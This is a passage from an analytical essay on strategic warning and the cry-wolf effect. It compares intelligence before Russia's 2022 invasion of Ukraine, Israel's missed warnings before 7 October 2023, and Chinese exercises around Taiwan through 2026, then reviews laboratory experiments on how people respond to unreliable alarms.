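In Politico's oral history *'Something Was Badly Wrong'*, General Paul Nakasone, the head of the NSA, recalls being convinced by 11 October 2021 that Russia would invade. The Washington Post later interviewed more than three dozen officials and found that American intelligence had penetrated Russia's political leadership, spying apparatus and military, according to Espreso's summary, *Five takeaways from The Post's examination of the road to war* (2022). Several former officials told The Intercept (2022) that they doubted the United States could read Putin's own communications. They thought it had probably intercepted the communications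 of other officials, more and more of whom had to know the plan as he issued orders.

Hot Air's *U.S. struggled to convince allies and Zelensky of risk of Ukraine invasion* (2022) quotes Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, from the Post as saying that Putin had sharply increased funding for military contingencies and reserves while other pressing needs, such as the pandemic, went short. In the weeks before the invasion, American officials also pointed to blood supplies moving towards the border. These signs help distinguish a planned attack from a show of force, because a government that only wants to frighten its neighbour can do so with tanks, which are easy to photograph, and has little reason to send blood.

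This account comes mostly from officials whose warnings had come true and who had reason to remember being certain. But the warnings were public before the event, so the officials cannot have made them up afterward.

The spring build-up also damaged the credibility of American warnings less than one might expect, because in April 2021 the American commander in Europe had rated the risk of invasion over the following weeks as "low to medium". That forecast proved right, and analysts learned what a large Russian build-up without an attack looked like. Karen Pierce, then Britain's ambassador in Washington, told Politico that a few people in the British system had at first taken the autumn build-up for sabre-rattling because the one in April had come to nothing, "but not for very long."

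### Why Paris, Berlin and Kyiv doubted

Of the European allies, only Britain and the Baltic states fully accepted the American assessment at first, according to the Washington Post account quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Road to War* (2022). French and German officials remembered American claims about Iraq before the 2003 war, and some also recalled that Washington had just overestimated how long the Afghan government would survive. By the test that follows from Grabo's work, the quiet end of the spring build-up was not a fair reason to discount the source, but Iraq was, because the Americans had been wrong there about the facts and not merely the date.

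French and German officials also doubted that Putin would start such a costly war. General Thierry Burkhard, the French chief of defence staff, said after the invasion that his services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous" cost and thought Russia had other options. They were right about the cost. Bruno Kahl, the head of German foreign intelligence, was in Kyiv for talks when the invasion began.

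The warnings lost some credibility when predicted dates passed without an attack. American officials suggested that Russia might attack around 20 January, and Biden told allies that it might do so on 16 February. Clingendael Spectator's *Misreading signs of Putin's war preparation in Ukraine* pointed out that some claims attributed to American intelligence had not come true, and RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* notes that critics mocked the statements by invoking the boy who cried wolf. It is unclear whether Russia had ever chosen those dates. If it had and then postponed the attack, the warnings were as sound as those from Berlin in the winter of 1939–40.

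Zabrodskyi and colleagues, two of whom took part in Ukrainian decisions during the war, write that until days before the invasion Ukrainian intelligence saw a big offensive in Donbas, the eastern region where fighting had gone on since 2014, as the most dangerous possibility. It thought Russia would most likely spend months destabilising Ukraine politically, then attack in early summer. It took the force in Belarus for a diversion because that force looked too small to surround Kyiv and the ground north of the city was bad for an attack.

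Intercepted conversations strengthened this belief. The Russian soldiers in Belarus did not expect to go to war and were not preparing for heavy fighting. They were sincere, like the Egyptian troops on the canal in 1973, because most Russian units received their orders no more than a day before the invasion. The Ukrainians saw that the tactical evidence contradicted the Western warnings and concluded that the warnings reflected a Russian influence campaign.

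The burden of responding mattered too. Zabrodskyi and colleagues stress that full mobilisation would have been very hard on the economy, since Russia could keep up the threat and delay its attack for a long time. President Volodymyr Zelensky complained in January 2022 that talk of invasion was causing panic in the markets, and he later said that people would have fled the country. His army's commander, Valery Zaluzhny, wanted to mobilise faster.

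If months of waiting raise the cost of mobilising in the earlier model from 5 to 25, mobilising becomes worthwhile only when the chance of attack reaches 42%, up from 8%. A defender who had seen one false alarm, and so put the chance at 33%, would refuse full mobilisation but accept lower-cost measures. Ukraine did roughly this. It began moving ammunition out of its main depots a week before the invasion and dispersed its aircraft and air defences in the last hours.

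Ukraine also kept about half its manoeuvre forces in Donbas, and ordered troops towards the northern approaches only about seven hours before the attack. Many were not in position when the attack began, and north of Kyiv the Russians outnumbered the Ukrainians by 12 to 1.

### Was the spring build-up meant as conditioning?

Muzyka argues that Russia probably stretched its preparations over 11 months to lull Ukraine and the West by making each change look small. His best evidence is that Russia could move faster. It sent 70% of its eastern district's land forces to Belarus in about a month, and he estimates that it could bring 100–120 battalion tactical groups to NATO's borders in two months.

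However, by his own account there was no further build-up between the spring and October, so this was not a steady increase like the one in the story about German jamming. Putin may also have delayed because he was undecided, and American officials still thought in December that he had not made the final decision.

Zabrodskyi and colleagues say the spring build-up was meant to pressure Western governments to seek Ukrainian concessions, place equipment for a later invasion, and test how Ukraine's partners would react. They do not list lulling anyone as a purpose. They call the build-up a mobilisation exercise and date the Russian security service's planning for an occupation to July 2021. Their report, which they describe as testimony, has no citations because much of its material is secret.

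Bielieskov, writing before the invasion, thought Russia was warning the new Biden administration against bringing Ukraine closer to NATO. He notes that Washington considered a $100 million military aid package for Ukraine during the scare but decided against it. If he is right, Russia wanted its troops to alarm people, whereas conditioning requires people to stop being alarmed. Shoigu seems to have exaggerated the deployment by naming whole armies when only parts of them had moved.

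A single false alarm is also a weak way to condition anyone. Pierce's remark is the clearest evidence that the spring build-up had this effect on any government, and the effect she describes was small and brief. The deceptions of February 2022, such as the exercise in Belarus and the claimed withdrawal, were surely deliberate, but they do not show that anyone in Moscow had planned the spring build-up as a deception.

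The spring build-up may have helped Russia mainly through what its leaders learned from it. According to Zabrodskyi and colleagues, they saw that Western governments were waiting for supporting units to appear as the sign of a real attack, and that Russia could bring those units up faster than the West could send weapons. Such a sign is of little use to a defender if the attacker can delay it until there is no time left to respond.

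### Hamas's drills and the Friday riots

From December 2020, Hamas and other armed groups in Gaza held joint drills called Strong Pillar and published films of them. The fourth took place in September 2023, less than a month before the attack. Israeli lookouts also reported that Hamas was studying the border defences and rehearsing how to breach them.

Wirtz cites reports that Israeli intelligence had also obtained a copy of Hamas's plan, code-named Jericho Wall, at least a year before the attack. In July 2023 an intelligence analyst warned that Hamas was training to carry out at least part of the plan, and the warning reached intelligence officers of the units on the border. Officials did not dispute that the plan and the training were real, but they thought Hamas was incapable of anything so ambitious.

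Throughout the summer Hamas also organised violent riots at the border fence on Fridays, but Friday 6 October was unusually quiet. According to *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, Ynetnews' report on the Israeli army's inquiry into that night, the calm made soldiers more complacent. Some commanders went away for the first time after weeks of tense weekends, and others had their children on base for the Simchat Torah holiday. The riots had taught the garrison to associate danger with noise, so the quiet reassured them. The inquiry's reported findings don't suggest that Hamas planned this contrast, although it would have had good reason to keep the fence calm that day.

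### The night of 6–7 October

The best-known sign was the activation in Gaza of Israeli SIM cards, mostly linked to Hamas's elite Nukhba force. Fighters with these cards could use their phones inside Israel. Early reports said 1,000 cards had been switched on at once. The army and Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, replied in a joint statement that there were only a few dozen, and that Hamas had activated all of them in previous incidents (quoted in Israel National News, *Hamas invasion of Israel*). Shin Bet's inquiry later found that 45 cards were activated gradually from the evening of 5 October (Michigan Public, 2025).

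| Israeli time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:00, 6 October | The army's southern commander, Yaron Finkelman, and the Gaza Division's intelligence officer learn of the SIM cards. |
| 21:00–23:30 | Intelligence officials assure commanders that this has happened many times before. |
| About 03:00, 7 October | Finkelman hears that the Nukhba forces have not disappeared. |
| 04:30 | The head of Shin Bet, Ronen Bar, briefs his deputies on the signs. The agency sends a small team south in case of an infiltration. |
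| 06:29 | Hamas attacks. |

The Jerusalem Post is the source for the evening entries, and Ilnai's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) is the source for the reassuring message at 03:00. Finkelman had cut short a holiday in the north to return to his headquarters, but an army source quoted in Israel Hayom's *Revealed* (2024) described the Military Intelligence Directorate as "disengaged".

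According to Ynetnews, the inquiry counted at least five warning signs, including suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket units. Officials found an explanation for each, usually that something similar had happened in earlier weeks, months or years. They also thought Hamas might be nervous because a cabinet leak had suggested that Israel was considering killing Hamas's leaders. Al Jazeera's *What does the report into Israeli military failures on October 7 say?* adds that commanders relied on signs that Hamas was only holding an exercise.

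The signs never reached the lowest level of intelligence alert. Finkelman and the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, decided not to raise the readiness of the 671 soldiers on duty with the Gaza Division, and planned more aerial surveillance for the next day. Hamas killed 157 of those soldiers. By the army's count, reported in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*, about 5,500 attackers crossed the fence through 114 breaches.

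Shin Bet's explanation depends on a single comparison with 2022, when Hamas activated a similar number of SIM cards at the same time of year. Hamas's reason for doing so is unclear. It may have been checking its equipment, rehearsing, or preparing an attack that it then put off. The last two are plausible because the army's inquiry found that Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, had begun planning the assault as early as 2017, according to the German broadcaster DW. If Hamas was rehearsing or had postponed an attack, the 2022 activation should have made Israeli analysts more worried about the next one.

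### What the false alarms do and do not explain

Waking 671 soldiers would have been a small burden. If it was a tenth of the burden of the mobilisation in the earlier model, 0.5 instead of 5, it would be worth doing whenever the chance of attack was above 1 in 120. By Laplace's rule, the chance would fall that low only after 118 false alarms, and "many times before" probably meant fewer than that.

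But the Israelis expected a much smaller attack. The joint statement said that both services had thought of rocket fire or a very limited infiltration, and the army had planned for a ground attack at up to eight points, while Hamas had more than 60 routes. If being alert would save the defender only a tenth as much, the threshold rises to 1 in 12, which ten false alarms would reach.

The generals also worried about exposing their sources. Ynetnews reports that they left the troops uninformed partly so that Hamas, which watched Israeli movements, would not realise that Israel had detected its secret activity. If they valued the source at 4.5, the cost of an alert would return to 5. If they also expected only a small raid, they would need to think the chance of attack was above 5 in 6 before raising an alert. The inquiry concluded that the army could have raised readiness without exposing its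 sources.

Hamas deliberately encouraged the belief that it did not want war. Wirtz describes how its members discussed their decision not to renew hostilities on lines they knew Israel was tapping, and kept the real plan to couriers and secure landlines. There is much less evidence that Hamas meant the drills, the riots or the earlier SIM activations to dull Israeli reactions. An armed group has to train anyway, and published films also help to recruit members and impress rivals. Whatever Hamas intended, the drills did not mislead the analyst who warned in July.

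Israel's own assumptions contributed at least as much to the surprise as Hamas's drills did. According to army findings reported by Ynetnews, the Israelis thought that governing Gaza had made Hamas more cautious, and they trusted the border barrier so much that they reduced the number of troops behind it. In the months before the attack, they dismissed warnings mainly because Hamas seemed incapable of such an operation. On the last night, when officers needed a quick explanation for each new report, they dismissed the reports mainly because similar alarms had proved false before. As with the exercises of 1973, the earlier false alarms mostly gave people a reason to keep an opinion they already held.

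### Why the responses differed

American analysts had several independent kinds of evidence about Russia. They had its plans, budgets and intercepted orders, along with commercial satellite pictures of its tanks. Russia could have massed the tanks for show, as it did in spring 2021, but it would have had trouble faking the rest.

On the night of 6 October, the SIM cards were Israel's main warning sign, and Israel Hayom's *The signs were there* (2024) reports that officials found few other significant signs as the hours passed. The army's inquiry attributes this partly to the army's own choices. Unit 8200, its signals intelligence unit, monitored Hamas's leaders but had a policy of not monitoring lower commanders or ordinary fighters, hundreds of whom knew of the attack by Friday evening. No single officer saw all the signs that did arrive, and according to the inquiry, an officer who had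 seen them all would probably have raised the alert.

The earlier false alarms also differed between the two cases. Russia's spring 2021 build-up had lacked hospitals and ammunition, so their arrival the following winter was a useful warning. Hamas's use of SIM cards in 2023 looked much like its use of them in 2022, so analysts had little to distinguish a real attack from another false alarm. Nobody doubted that Russia could invade, so the argument was about Putin's intent, and the Americans had good sources on that. Israel doubted both Hamas's intent and its ability, even after obtaining a copy of the plan.

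The Americans also had more time and less to lose if they were wrong. They had more than four months to find further evidence, while Finkelman had about nine hours, mostly at night on a holiday. A wrong warning would have embarrassed Washington, but Zelensky risked emptying Ukrainian factories and frightening away Ukrainian investors, which may be part of why he found the warnings harder to believe.

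The modest precautions that Ukraine did take helped a great deal. In the first 48 hours of the invasion, Russia struck about 75% of Ukraine's stationary air-defence sites but only about 10% of the mobile ones.

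## Chinese exercises around Taiwan, to the end of 2026

China claims Taiwan, a self-governing island of 23 million people, and has never ruled out taking it by force. From August 2022 to December 2025 the Chinese military held at least one large exercise around the island every year, and its aircraft and ships still come close almost daily. By mid-November 2026 no attack had followed. Taiwan's government fears that an exercise could turn into an attack, while Beijing calls its activity routine and lawful. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether it plans an attack, so this case can only test the reasoning on each side.

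### Six large exercises

The series began when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. The table shows how many military aircraft Taiwan's defence ministry counted on the busiest day of each exercise.

| Dates | Name | Aircraft on busiest day | Notice given | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 August 2022 | None | 68 | About a day and a half | Pelosi's visit |
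| 8–10 April 2023 | Joint Sword | 91 | Same morning | Taiwan's president met Pelosi's successor in California |
| 23–24 May 2024 | Joint Sword-2024A | 62 | Same morning | Inauguration of President Lai Ching-te |
| 14 October 2024 | Joint Sword-2024B | 153 | Same morning | Lai's National Day speech |
| 1–2 April 2025 | Strait Thunder-2025A, named on the second day | 76 | Same morning | Lai called China a hostile foreign force |
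| 29–30 December 2025 | Justice Mission 2025 | 130 | Same morning | American and Japanese support for Taiwan |

Since 2022, China has announced its exercises so late that Taiwan has had almost no time to prepare. Taiwan learns more from watching ships leave port than from the announcements.

The exercises have also moved closer to what a blockade would require. Militarnyi's *China Practices Taiwan Blockade in “Just Mission 2025” Military Exercises* (2025) contrasts isolated shows of force in 2022 with closed zones that tightly covered the island in 2025. The Global Taiwan Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, lists "blockading key ports and territory" among the aims China announced for Justice Mission 2025. The Taiwan Security Monitor, a research group at George Mason University, found that the exercise included the closest live fire to date and, for the first time in a joint exercise,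 a Type 075 amphibious assault ship, which carries helicopters and landing craft. Tang's *PLA Justice Mission 2025 Further Rehearses Taiwan Invasion Operations* (2026) judges the exercise broadly similar to earlier drills in size and location, but more advanced in its invasion rehearsals.

The ships began to leave on 31 December, and Taiwan's government said the exercise had failed to impose a blockade, according to AFP's *China slams countries that criticised Taiwan drills as 'irresponsible'* (2025). China had announced no further exercise of this kind by mid-November 2026.

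### Daily flights and patrols

Between the large exercises, Chinese aircraft fly into Taiwan's air defence identification zone, an area beyond its own airspace where it asks aircraft to identify themselves. Many also cross the median line, an unofficial boundary down the middle of the Taiwan Strait. Taiwan's ruling Democratic Progressive Party counted 380 flights in 2020, 1,738 in 2022, 4,734 in 2023 and 5,709 in 2025, according to *China incursions surge 15-fold* (Chen and Hetherington, 2026). *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low* (Zhang, 2026) gives a slightly lower total for 2025, of more than 5,400.

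The flights fell by half in the first ten months of 2026, to 2,264 from 4,569 in the same months of 2025 (Connell, 2026, *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update*). Meanwhile, Chinese coast guard and other government ships became much more common.

| Months of 2026 | Military flights per month | Government ships detected per month |
|---|---|---|
| January–May | 173–274 | 46 at most |
| June | 208 | 110 |
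| July | 260 | 116 |
| August | 173 | 160 |
| September | 255 | 114 |
| October | 232 | 165 |

The navy's presence changed less, at five to nine warships a day. The Chinese military also flies what Taiwan calls joint combat readiness patrols, in which aircraft operate with warships. It flew five in October, the most in any month of the year, and the patrol days accounted for 48% of that month's flights. Connell also counted 66 incursions by Chinese government vessels in the year to October, many of them around Kinmen and Dongsha, two outlying islands that Taiwan holds.

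### Why routine activity might shorten the warning

Routine exercises could shorten warning time, the interval between the first clear sign of an attack and the attack itself.

Once Chinese ships, aircraft and rocket units are in place around Taiwan, they could switch from exercise to war in minutes instead of days or weeks, according to The Maritime Executive's *China Launches Massive Naval Drill Simulating Blockade of Taiwan* (2025). Taiwan would then have less time to respond, even if its officers stayed fully alert. Soviet exercises in 1968 similarly shortened the time needed to invade Czechoslovakia.

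Frequent activity also makes each movement less informative. A fleet east of Taiwan would once have been a strong sign of trouble, but now it may be routine. The Maritime Executive also mentions this risk of complacency, including among Taiwan's allies. US President Donald Trump gave a possible example during Justice Mission, when he said he was not concerned because China held naval drills near Taiwan "all the time". He may have had other reasons to play the exercise down, such as his relations with China's leader, Xi Jinping.

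Wellington Koo, Taiwan's defence minister, told reporters on 24 June 2026 that "we believe the warning time is shortening", according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says warning time for any China attack is shortening*. He concluded that the armed forces had to check that they could respond immediately. He did not say how much shorter the warning time had become, and his government had a reason to stress the danger because it was trying to raise defence spending to 5% of national income. But the ships are visibly closer than they were in 2020, so the claim does not depend on his word.

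### Rehearsing an exercise that turns into an attack

Koo was speaking during the Immediate Combat Readiness Exercise, a five-day drill that began on 22 June. Reuters (2026) reported that Taiwan's military had begun to base some of its drills on a scenario in which China suddenly turns a regular exercise into a real attack. The June drill covered the last period before fighting starts. According to *Amid PLA pressure, Taiwan starts drill to simulate rapid deployment* (Chung, 2026), it tested whether units could prepare and deploy quickly once ordered. Troops took up tactical positions, guarded infrastructure and tested their command and supply systems. Tanks drove through the streets of Taoyuan, home to the island's largest airport.

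The drill is a sensible answer to short warning. A defender who needs two days to get ready has to act on early, doubtful signs, which Israel failed to do in 1973. One that needs only a few hours can wait for better evidence and will respond to fewer false alarms. But the ministry announced the June exercise a day in advance, so the exercise tested how fast troops could move, not how fast their commanders could recognise an attack. AP (2026) reported that later drills could be impromptu and include real-time responses to Chinese exercises, which would come closer to testing both.

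Taiwan also has to respond to the daily flights. NDTV Profit's *Taiwan Detects 5 PLA Aircraft Sorties, 8 PLAN Vessels Around Island* (2026) describes the usual response as sending up patrol aircraft, deploying naval vessels and activating coastal missile systems. In October 2020 Yen De-fa, then defence minister, told parliament that the air force had scrambled 2,972 times that year at a cost of T$25.5 billion (nearly $900 million), or about $300,000 per scramble. But the ruling party counted only 380 Chinese flights for 2020, so the total probably includes routine patrols and does not show what one Chinese approach costs Taiwan.

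In 2021 a deputy minister said that Taiwan's air force no longer sent fighters to meet every Chinese aircraft and mostly tracked them with ground-based missile units. As in the earlier model, less demanding responses let a defender keep them up for longer. Without that change, the fifteenfold growth in flights would have worn out Taiwan's pilots and aircraft even if no attack followed. The danger is that radar crews start tracking planes out of habit, without thinking about what they see.

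### More than 100 ships and no announcement

China has also massed ships without naming an exercise. A large deployment in December 2024 led Taiwan to raise its alert level. Telegraph India's *Over 100 Chinese ships deployed in East Asia* describes a bigger one a year later, when more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels spread from the Yellow Sea to the South China Sea and the Pacific. The number of ships near Taiwan did not rise much, and one official in the region called the deployment "apparently just routine exercises" less than four weeks before Justice Mission began.

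In October 2026 Taiwan was expecting another exercise. Koo said on 12 October that the latest round of Chinese drills would take place off China's coast, according to Focus Taiwan's *PLA drills not close to Taiwan* (2026). Two days later the aircraft carrier *Liaoning* began what Beijing called routine drills in the western Pacific. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan watching for large-scale PLA drills as peak season nears* (2026) reported that the ministry was watching closely because China usually holds its biggest exercises in November and December.

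On 3 November the ministry reported 49 military aircraft in 24 hours, the highest daily figure of the year, according to Antena 3's Romanian report *Amenințarea în jurul Taiwanului crește* (2026). That day Joseph Wu, the head of Taiwan's National Security Council, wrote that China had more than 100 vessels in the western Pacific.

Two American think tanks, the Institute for the Study of War and the American Enterprise Institute, analysed the deployment on 6 November. According to World Journal's *中國罕見3戰區水面兵力協同行動* (2026), they identified four naval groups between Taiwan and the American base on Guam, and a ring of coast guard and navy ships closer to Taiwan. The groups came from all three of China's coastal commands, which rarely operate together. The think tanks concluded that China was rehearsing how to isolate Taiwan on a larger scale than in Justice Mission. They suggested that China had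 stayed silent to make such deployments look normal and to give its opponents less time to detect preparations for a blockade or invasion.

A Taiwanese security official compared China's silence about its Pacific drills to a robber pointing a gun at a bank teller from inside his coat pocket, which frightens the teller without setting off the alarm. The official said that the drills included simulated attacks on cities, and that a Chinese submarine had fired an intercontinental missile from the Yellow Sea into the Chinese mainland, according to AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026). By 13 November about 70 vessels remained inside the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines and Borneo.

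Beijing's defence ministry said that the *Liaoning* was on routine annual training aimed at no particular country. *PLA's 'silent drills' around Taiwan region* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state-backed newspaper Global Times, argued that China has no duty to announce exercises and that its activity around Taiwan was changing from occasional operations to an "around-the-clock, regularized presence". It called this presence "visible and predictable", which is hard to reconcile with keeping the exercises secret.

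The silence makes the next deployment harder to interpret. Suppose China announced 19 of every 20 harmless large deployments, and would announce an exercise as cover for half of its attacks. Silence would then be ten times as likely before an attack as during a harmless deployment. If the chance of attack had been 1 in 11, silence would raise it to 1 in 2. But if China leaves half its harmless deployments unannounced, silence is equally likely in both cases, and the chance stays at 1 in 11.

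The starting figure of 1 in 11 comes from applying Laplace's rule to nine harmless deployments, the six in the table and the unannounced ones of December 2024, December 2025 and November 2026. With the earlier model's costs, that is barely enough to justify mobilising. An analyst who counted every patrol as an alarm would put the chance near zero, so the answer would depend on what was counted, as it did in 1973.

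### Preparations that an exercise could not hide

How much warning Taiwan can expect depends on the kind of attack. An invasion across the strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, would need far more than the ships and aircraft used in the exercises. The table gives a rough judgement of which preparations routine activity could explain.

| Preparation | Could routine activity explain it? | Needed for a blockade or missile strike? |
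|---|---|---|
| Warships and aircraft around Taiwan | Yes | Yes |
| Coast guard ships near its ports | Yes, increasingly | Yes, for a blockade |
| Troops boarding most of China's landing ships at once | No, though smaller landing drills are common | No |
| Civilian ferries leaving their normal routes | A few could, but not most of them | No |
| Fuel, ammunition, blood and field hospitals along the coast | Only in part and for a short time | In smaller amounts |
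| Large call-ups of reservists and cancelled leave | No | Mostly not |

The disappearance of civilian ferries from normal service would be a useful warning sign because companies, passengers and ship-tracking websites would all notice it. But China uses civilian ferries in landing exercises, so a few carrying military vehicles would prove little. Chinese reserve call-ups may be less informative to Taiwan than Egypt's were to Israel, because China has around two million active troops and could attack without a general call-up.

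China could also build up stocks gradually over years, much as Germany is said to have increased its radar jamming little by little. Taiwan should therefore compare coastal stocks with those of several years ago as well as last month's.

According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says 'unpredictable' China strengthens air and sea control nearby* (2026), the defence ministry's annual report says that China's recent exercises have all centred on controlling the sea lanes around Taiwan, and that China lacks the capability for an amphibious assault. If the ministry is right, Taiwan has most reason to fear a blockade or a bombardment in the short run. An exercise could hide these attacks best, and the forces that rehearse a blockade are the same ones that would carry it out.

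A blockade also benefits least from surprise. It works by keeping out fuel and food for weeks, so Taiwan and its allies would have time to respond after it began. Missile strikes, however, could in the first hours destroy aircraft and command posts that an alert defender would have dispersed. Shorter warning therefore matters most for missile strikes, a threat that the drills in June partly addressed. It matters less for an invasion, which would still give many signs beforehand.

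### Conditioning, training or pressure?

The named exercises are poor evidence of a plan to dull Taiwan's reactions. Beijing publicises them with posters and videos, and most followed a political event that had angered it. A planner who wants an opponent to stop paying attention does not usually fire missiles as a signal. Shen, in *Bluff or Substantial Deterrence*, judged that Justice Mission was more political signalling than credible rehearsal for war. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) thought it was both, practising parts of a campaign to isolate Taiwan while putting psychological pressure on the island and its allies. The exercises are still compatible with a later attack, because rehearsals improve the forces that would carry it out.

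The flights do not look like a steady programme of conditioning either, because a planner trying to get Taiwan used to Chinese aircraft would not have halved their number in 2026. The Central News Agency (Taiwan) report *中共擾台軍機減半* (2026) summarises several proposed reasons for the fall, including better relations between China and the United States, unofficial contacts between Beijing and Taipei, purges in the Chinese military and a change of strategy. Politics clearly affects the timing. Only 15 flights came near Taiwan between 24 and 28 September, around Xi's visit to Washington, after 82 in four days the week before.

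Fewer flights also make a surge easier to see. From January to October 2026 the average was about seven a day, so the 49 reported on 3 November were nearly seven times the usual number. In 2025, when the average was 15 a day, 49 flights would have been just over three times the usual number.

The unannounced deployments fit the conditioning argument better, but they have other explanations. A foreign intelligence source told Reuters that China wanted to apply pressure without a diplomatic backlash. Xi was about to host Trump at a summit in Shenzhen, and Taiwan was about to hold local elections. In *美國華府智庫：台灣九合一選舉前解放軍「無聲軍演」模擬孤立台灣*, 許 reports that Chen Shih-min, a political scientist at National Taiwan University, suggested that Beijing wanted to spare Trump embarrassment and that, by not announcing exercises, it was treating the waters as its own. 許 also mentions the fear that open threats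 would backfire with Taiwanese voters.

The Global Times editorial said that named exercises had let Taiwan's government settle into a familiar way of managing public opinion, and that the new presence had upset its expectations. Someone trying to lull Taiwan would welcome that familiarity, but the editorial treats it as a problem that Beijing has now solved. The editorial is propaganda and may not reflect military planning, but it suggests that Beijing wants to unsettle and tire Taiwan more than to reassure it.

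China is most likely training for a blockade and putting pressure on Taiwan at the same time, and any dulling effect is probably a by-product. This is little comfort to Taiwan, since Egypt's canal exercises probably began as ordinary training too. So far, outsiders have shown more signs of habituation than Taiwan, whose government publishes the counts every day and treated the silence in November as alarming.

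### The danger of mistaking an exercise for an attack

Taiwan is very unlikely to strike first as Israel did in 1967. China is much stronger, and the United States has not promised to fight for Taiwan, so striking first could lose Taiwan the American help it would need most. A first strike would almost surely leave Taiwan worse off than even a certain attack on its mobilised forces, so in the earlier model it is never the better choice. When Chinese missiles flew over the island in August 2022, the defence ministry did not sound the air-raid sirens because it judged the missiles too high to be a threat.

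A local clash is more plausible. In October 2022 Chiu Kuo-cheng, then defence minister, said that Taiwan would treat a Chinese aircraft or drone entering its territorial airspace as a first strike. Earlier rules had applied that term only to attacks with shells or missiles. Territorial airspace extends 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) from the coast, and the ruling party says that the exercise zones of 2025 repeatedly came close to that line. One pilot's navigational mistake could therefore count as the start of a war.

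In December 2025 Taiwan's defence ministry told parliament that in a sudden attack units would carry out their missions without waiting for orders. This would let them keep fighting after a strike on headquarters, but it leaves more decisions to officers who can see only part of what is happening. An officer who has just practised for a Chinese exercise that turns into an attack may be quicker to mistake an exercise for an attack. The rule is safest if it applies only after China has clearly opened fire.

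China could also misread Taiwan's preparations. On 24 June a spokeswoman for China's Taiwan Affairs Office said Taiwan's readiness drills showed an intent "to seek independence by force". She may not have believed it, and Beijing has little reason to fear a surprise attack from Taiwan of the kind some Soviet commanders may have feared from NATO during Able Archer. But if Taiwan deployed its army in response to a Chinese exercise while American ships moved closer, Chinese commanders would have to decide whether their opponents were still only exercising.

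The rules that European states adopted for announcing exercises do not apply in the strait. China published warnings to shipping before its live-fire drills of 12–17 October, the nearest of which was 159 nautical miles from Taiwan. Such warnings give areas and times, but not the number of ships taking part or when they will return. Beijing cut off official contact with Taipei in 2016, so Taiwanese commanders have no regular channel to ask for these details.

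## How people respond to unreliable automatic alarms

The cry-wolf effect is hard to measure from surprise attacks, because each happened once and the defenders were usually surprised for several reasons. In an experiment, a researcher can change the share of false alarms and keep everything else the same. In most laboratory studies, people responded to fewer alarms when more of them were false, but the effect nearly disappeared when they could check an alarm themselves and had time to do so. Studies of air traffic controllers, Ukrainian civilians and people threatened by tornadoes have had less consistent results.

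### Cancelled electric shocks

Shlomo Breznitz, an Israeli psychologist, threatened volunteers with electric shocks and described the results in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He cancelled some of the threats, announced new ones, and measured how much weaker the volunteers' reactions had become. He called this weakening the false alarm effect.

In Breznitz's basic set-up, warnings A, B and C led up to the shock, and the volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. He studied their fear and what they did about it. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as warning A began. Breznitz suspected that the timing of the decision explained how fear and protective behaviour were related, so he then used the instructions to control when volunteers had to decide. Fear and protective behaviour need not go together, and a government can stay frightened and do nothing, or keep sending troops to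 their posts after it has stopped worrying.

Relief may also weaken a reaction. In *Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock*, Hess and Breznitz made 96 people wait six minutes for a shock they could not avoid. Half of them also did a stressful task that ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. Judging by their heart rates, they then had less fear than the others, although the shock was just as certain. Soldiers who have just come off a long alert may likewise be less afraid.

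Breznitz found the false alarm effect strong and reliable, but he had used an intense threat so that differences in personality would matter less. His experiments are therefore better evidence that the effect exists than of its usual size. He also distinguished "naive" dangers, such as storms, from "cynical" ones, such as enemies, who can exploit false alarms. Nearly all later experiments used naive dangers.

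### Answering alarms as often as they are true

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), Bliss tested 138 students who did a demanding task while alarms went off. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the rate the alarms were true, answering about a quarter of them when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered all of them or none. The urgency of the alarms and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton reported the same experiment in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995).

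Psychologists call this behaviour probability matching, and it leads to fewer correct decisions than responding the same way every time. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while a person who answers three-quarters of them at random is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If only 25% are true, ignoring every alarm is right 75% of the time, and matching is again right 62.5% of the time. In the earlier model, a defender should also answer all alarms of a given kind or none, depending on whether they fall above or below the response threshold.

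Answering alarms at random can make sense against an enemy, as in the earlier game between attacker and defender, but the right proportion to answer there does not depend on the share of past alarms that were true. A sentry who answers one alarm in four because one in four has been real is making a mistake if the false alarms come from an unreliable machine, and would be right only by luck if an enemy were causing them.

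### Four experiments in a simulated chemical plant

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments, with 256 participants in all, on how people respond to unreliable alarms. Each participant ran a simulated chemical plant. About six containers a minute came past, and an alarm system showed a green or red light for each. The participant had five seconds to send the container for reworking or let it through, while also doing sums to order supplies.

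Manzey and colleagues used an alarm system that always caught 80% of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. They varied only how many containers were bad, which set the predictive value of a red light at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Participants practised on 100 containers and then saw the system's exact record, so they knew how far to trust it. They gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one.

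| Experiment | Participants | Could they check an alarm? | What they did when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No | Answered about 16% of alarms by the second half |
| 2 | 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | Checked almost all of them |
| 3 | 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | Checked most of them |
| 4 | 60 | Yes, but they had a third task to do | Ignored most of them |

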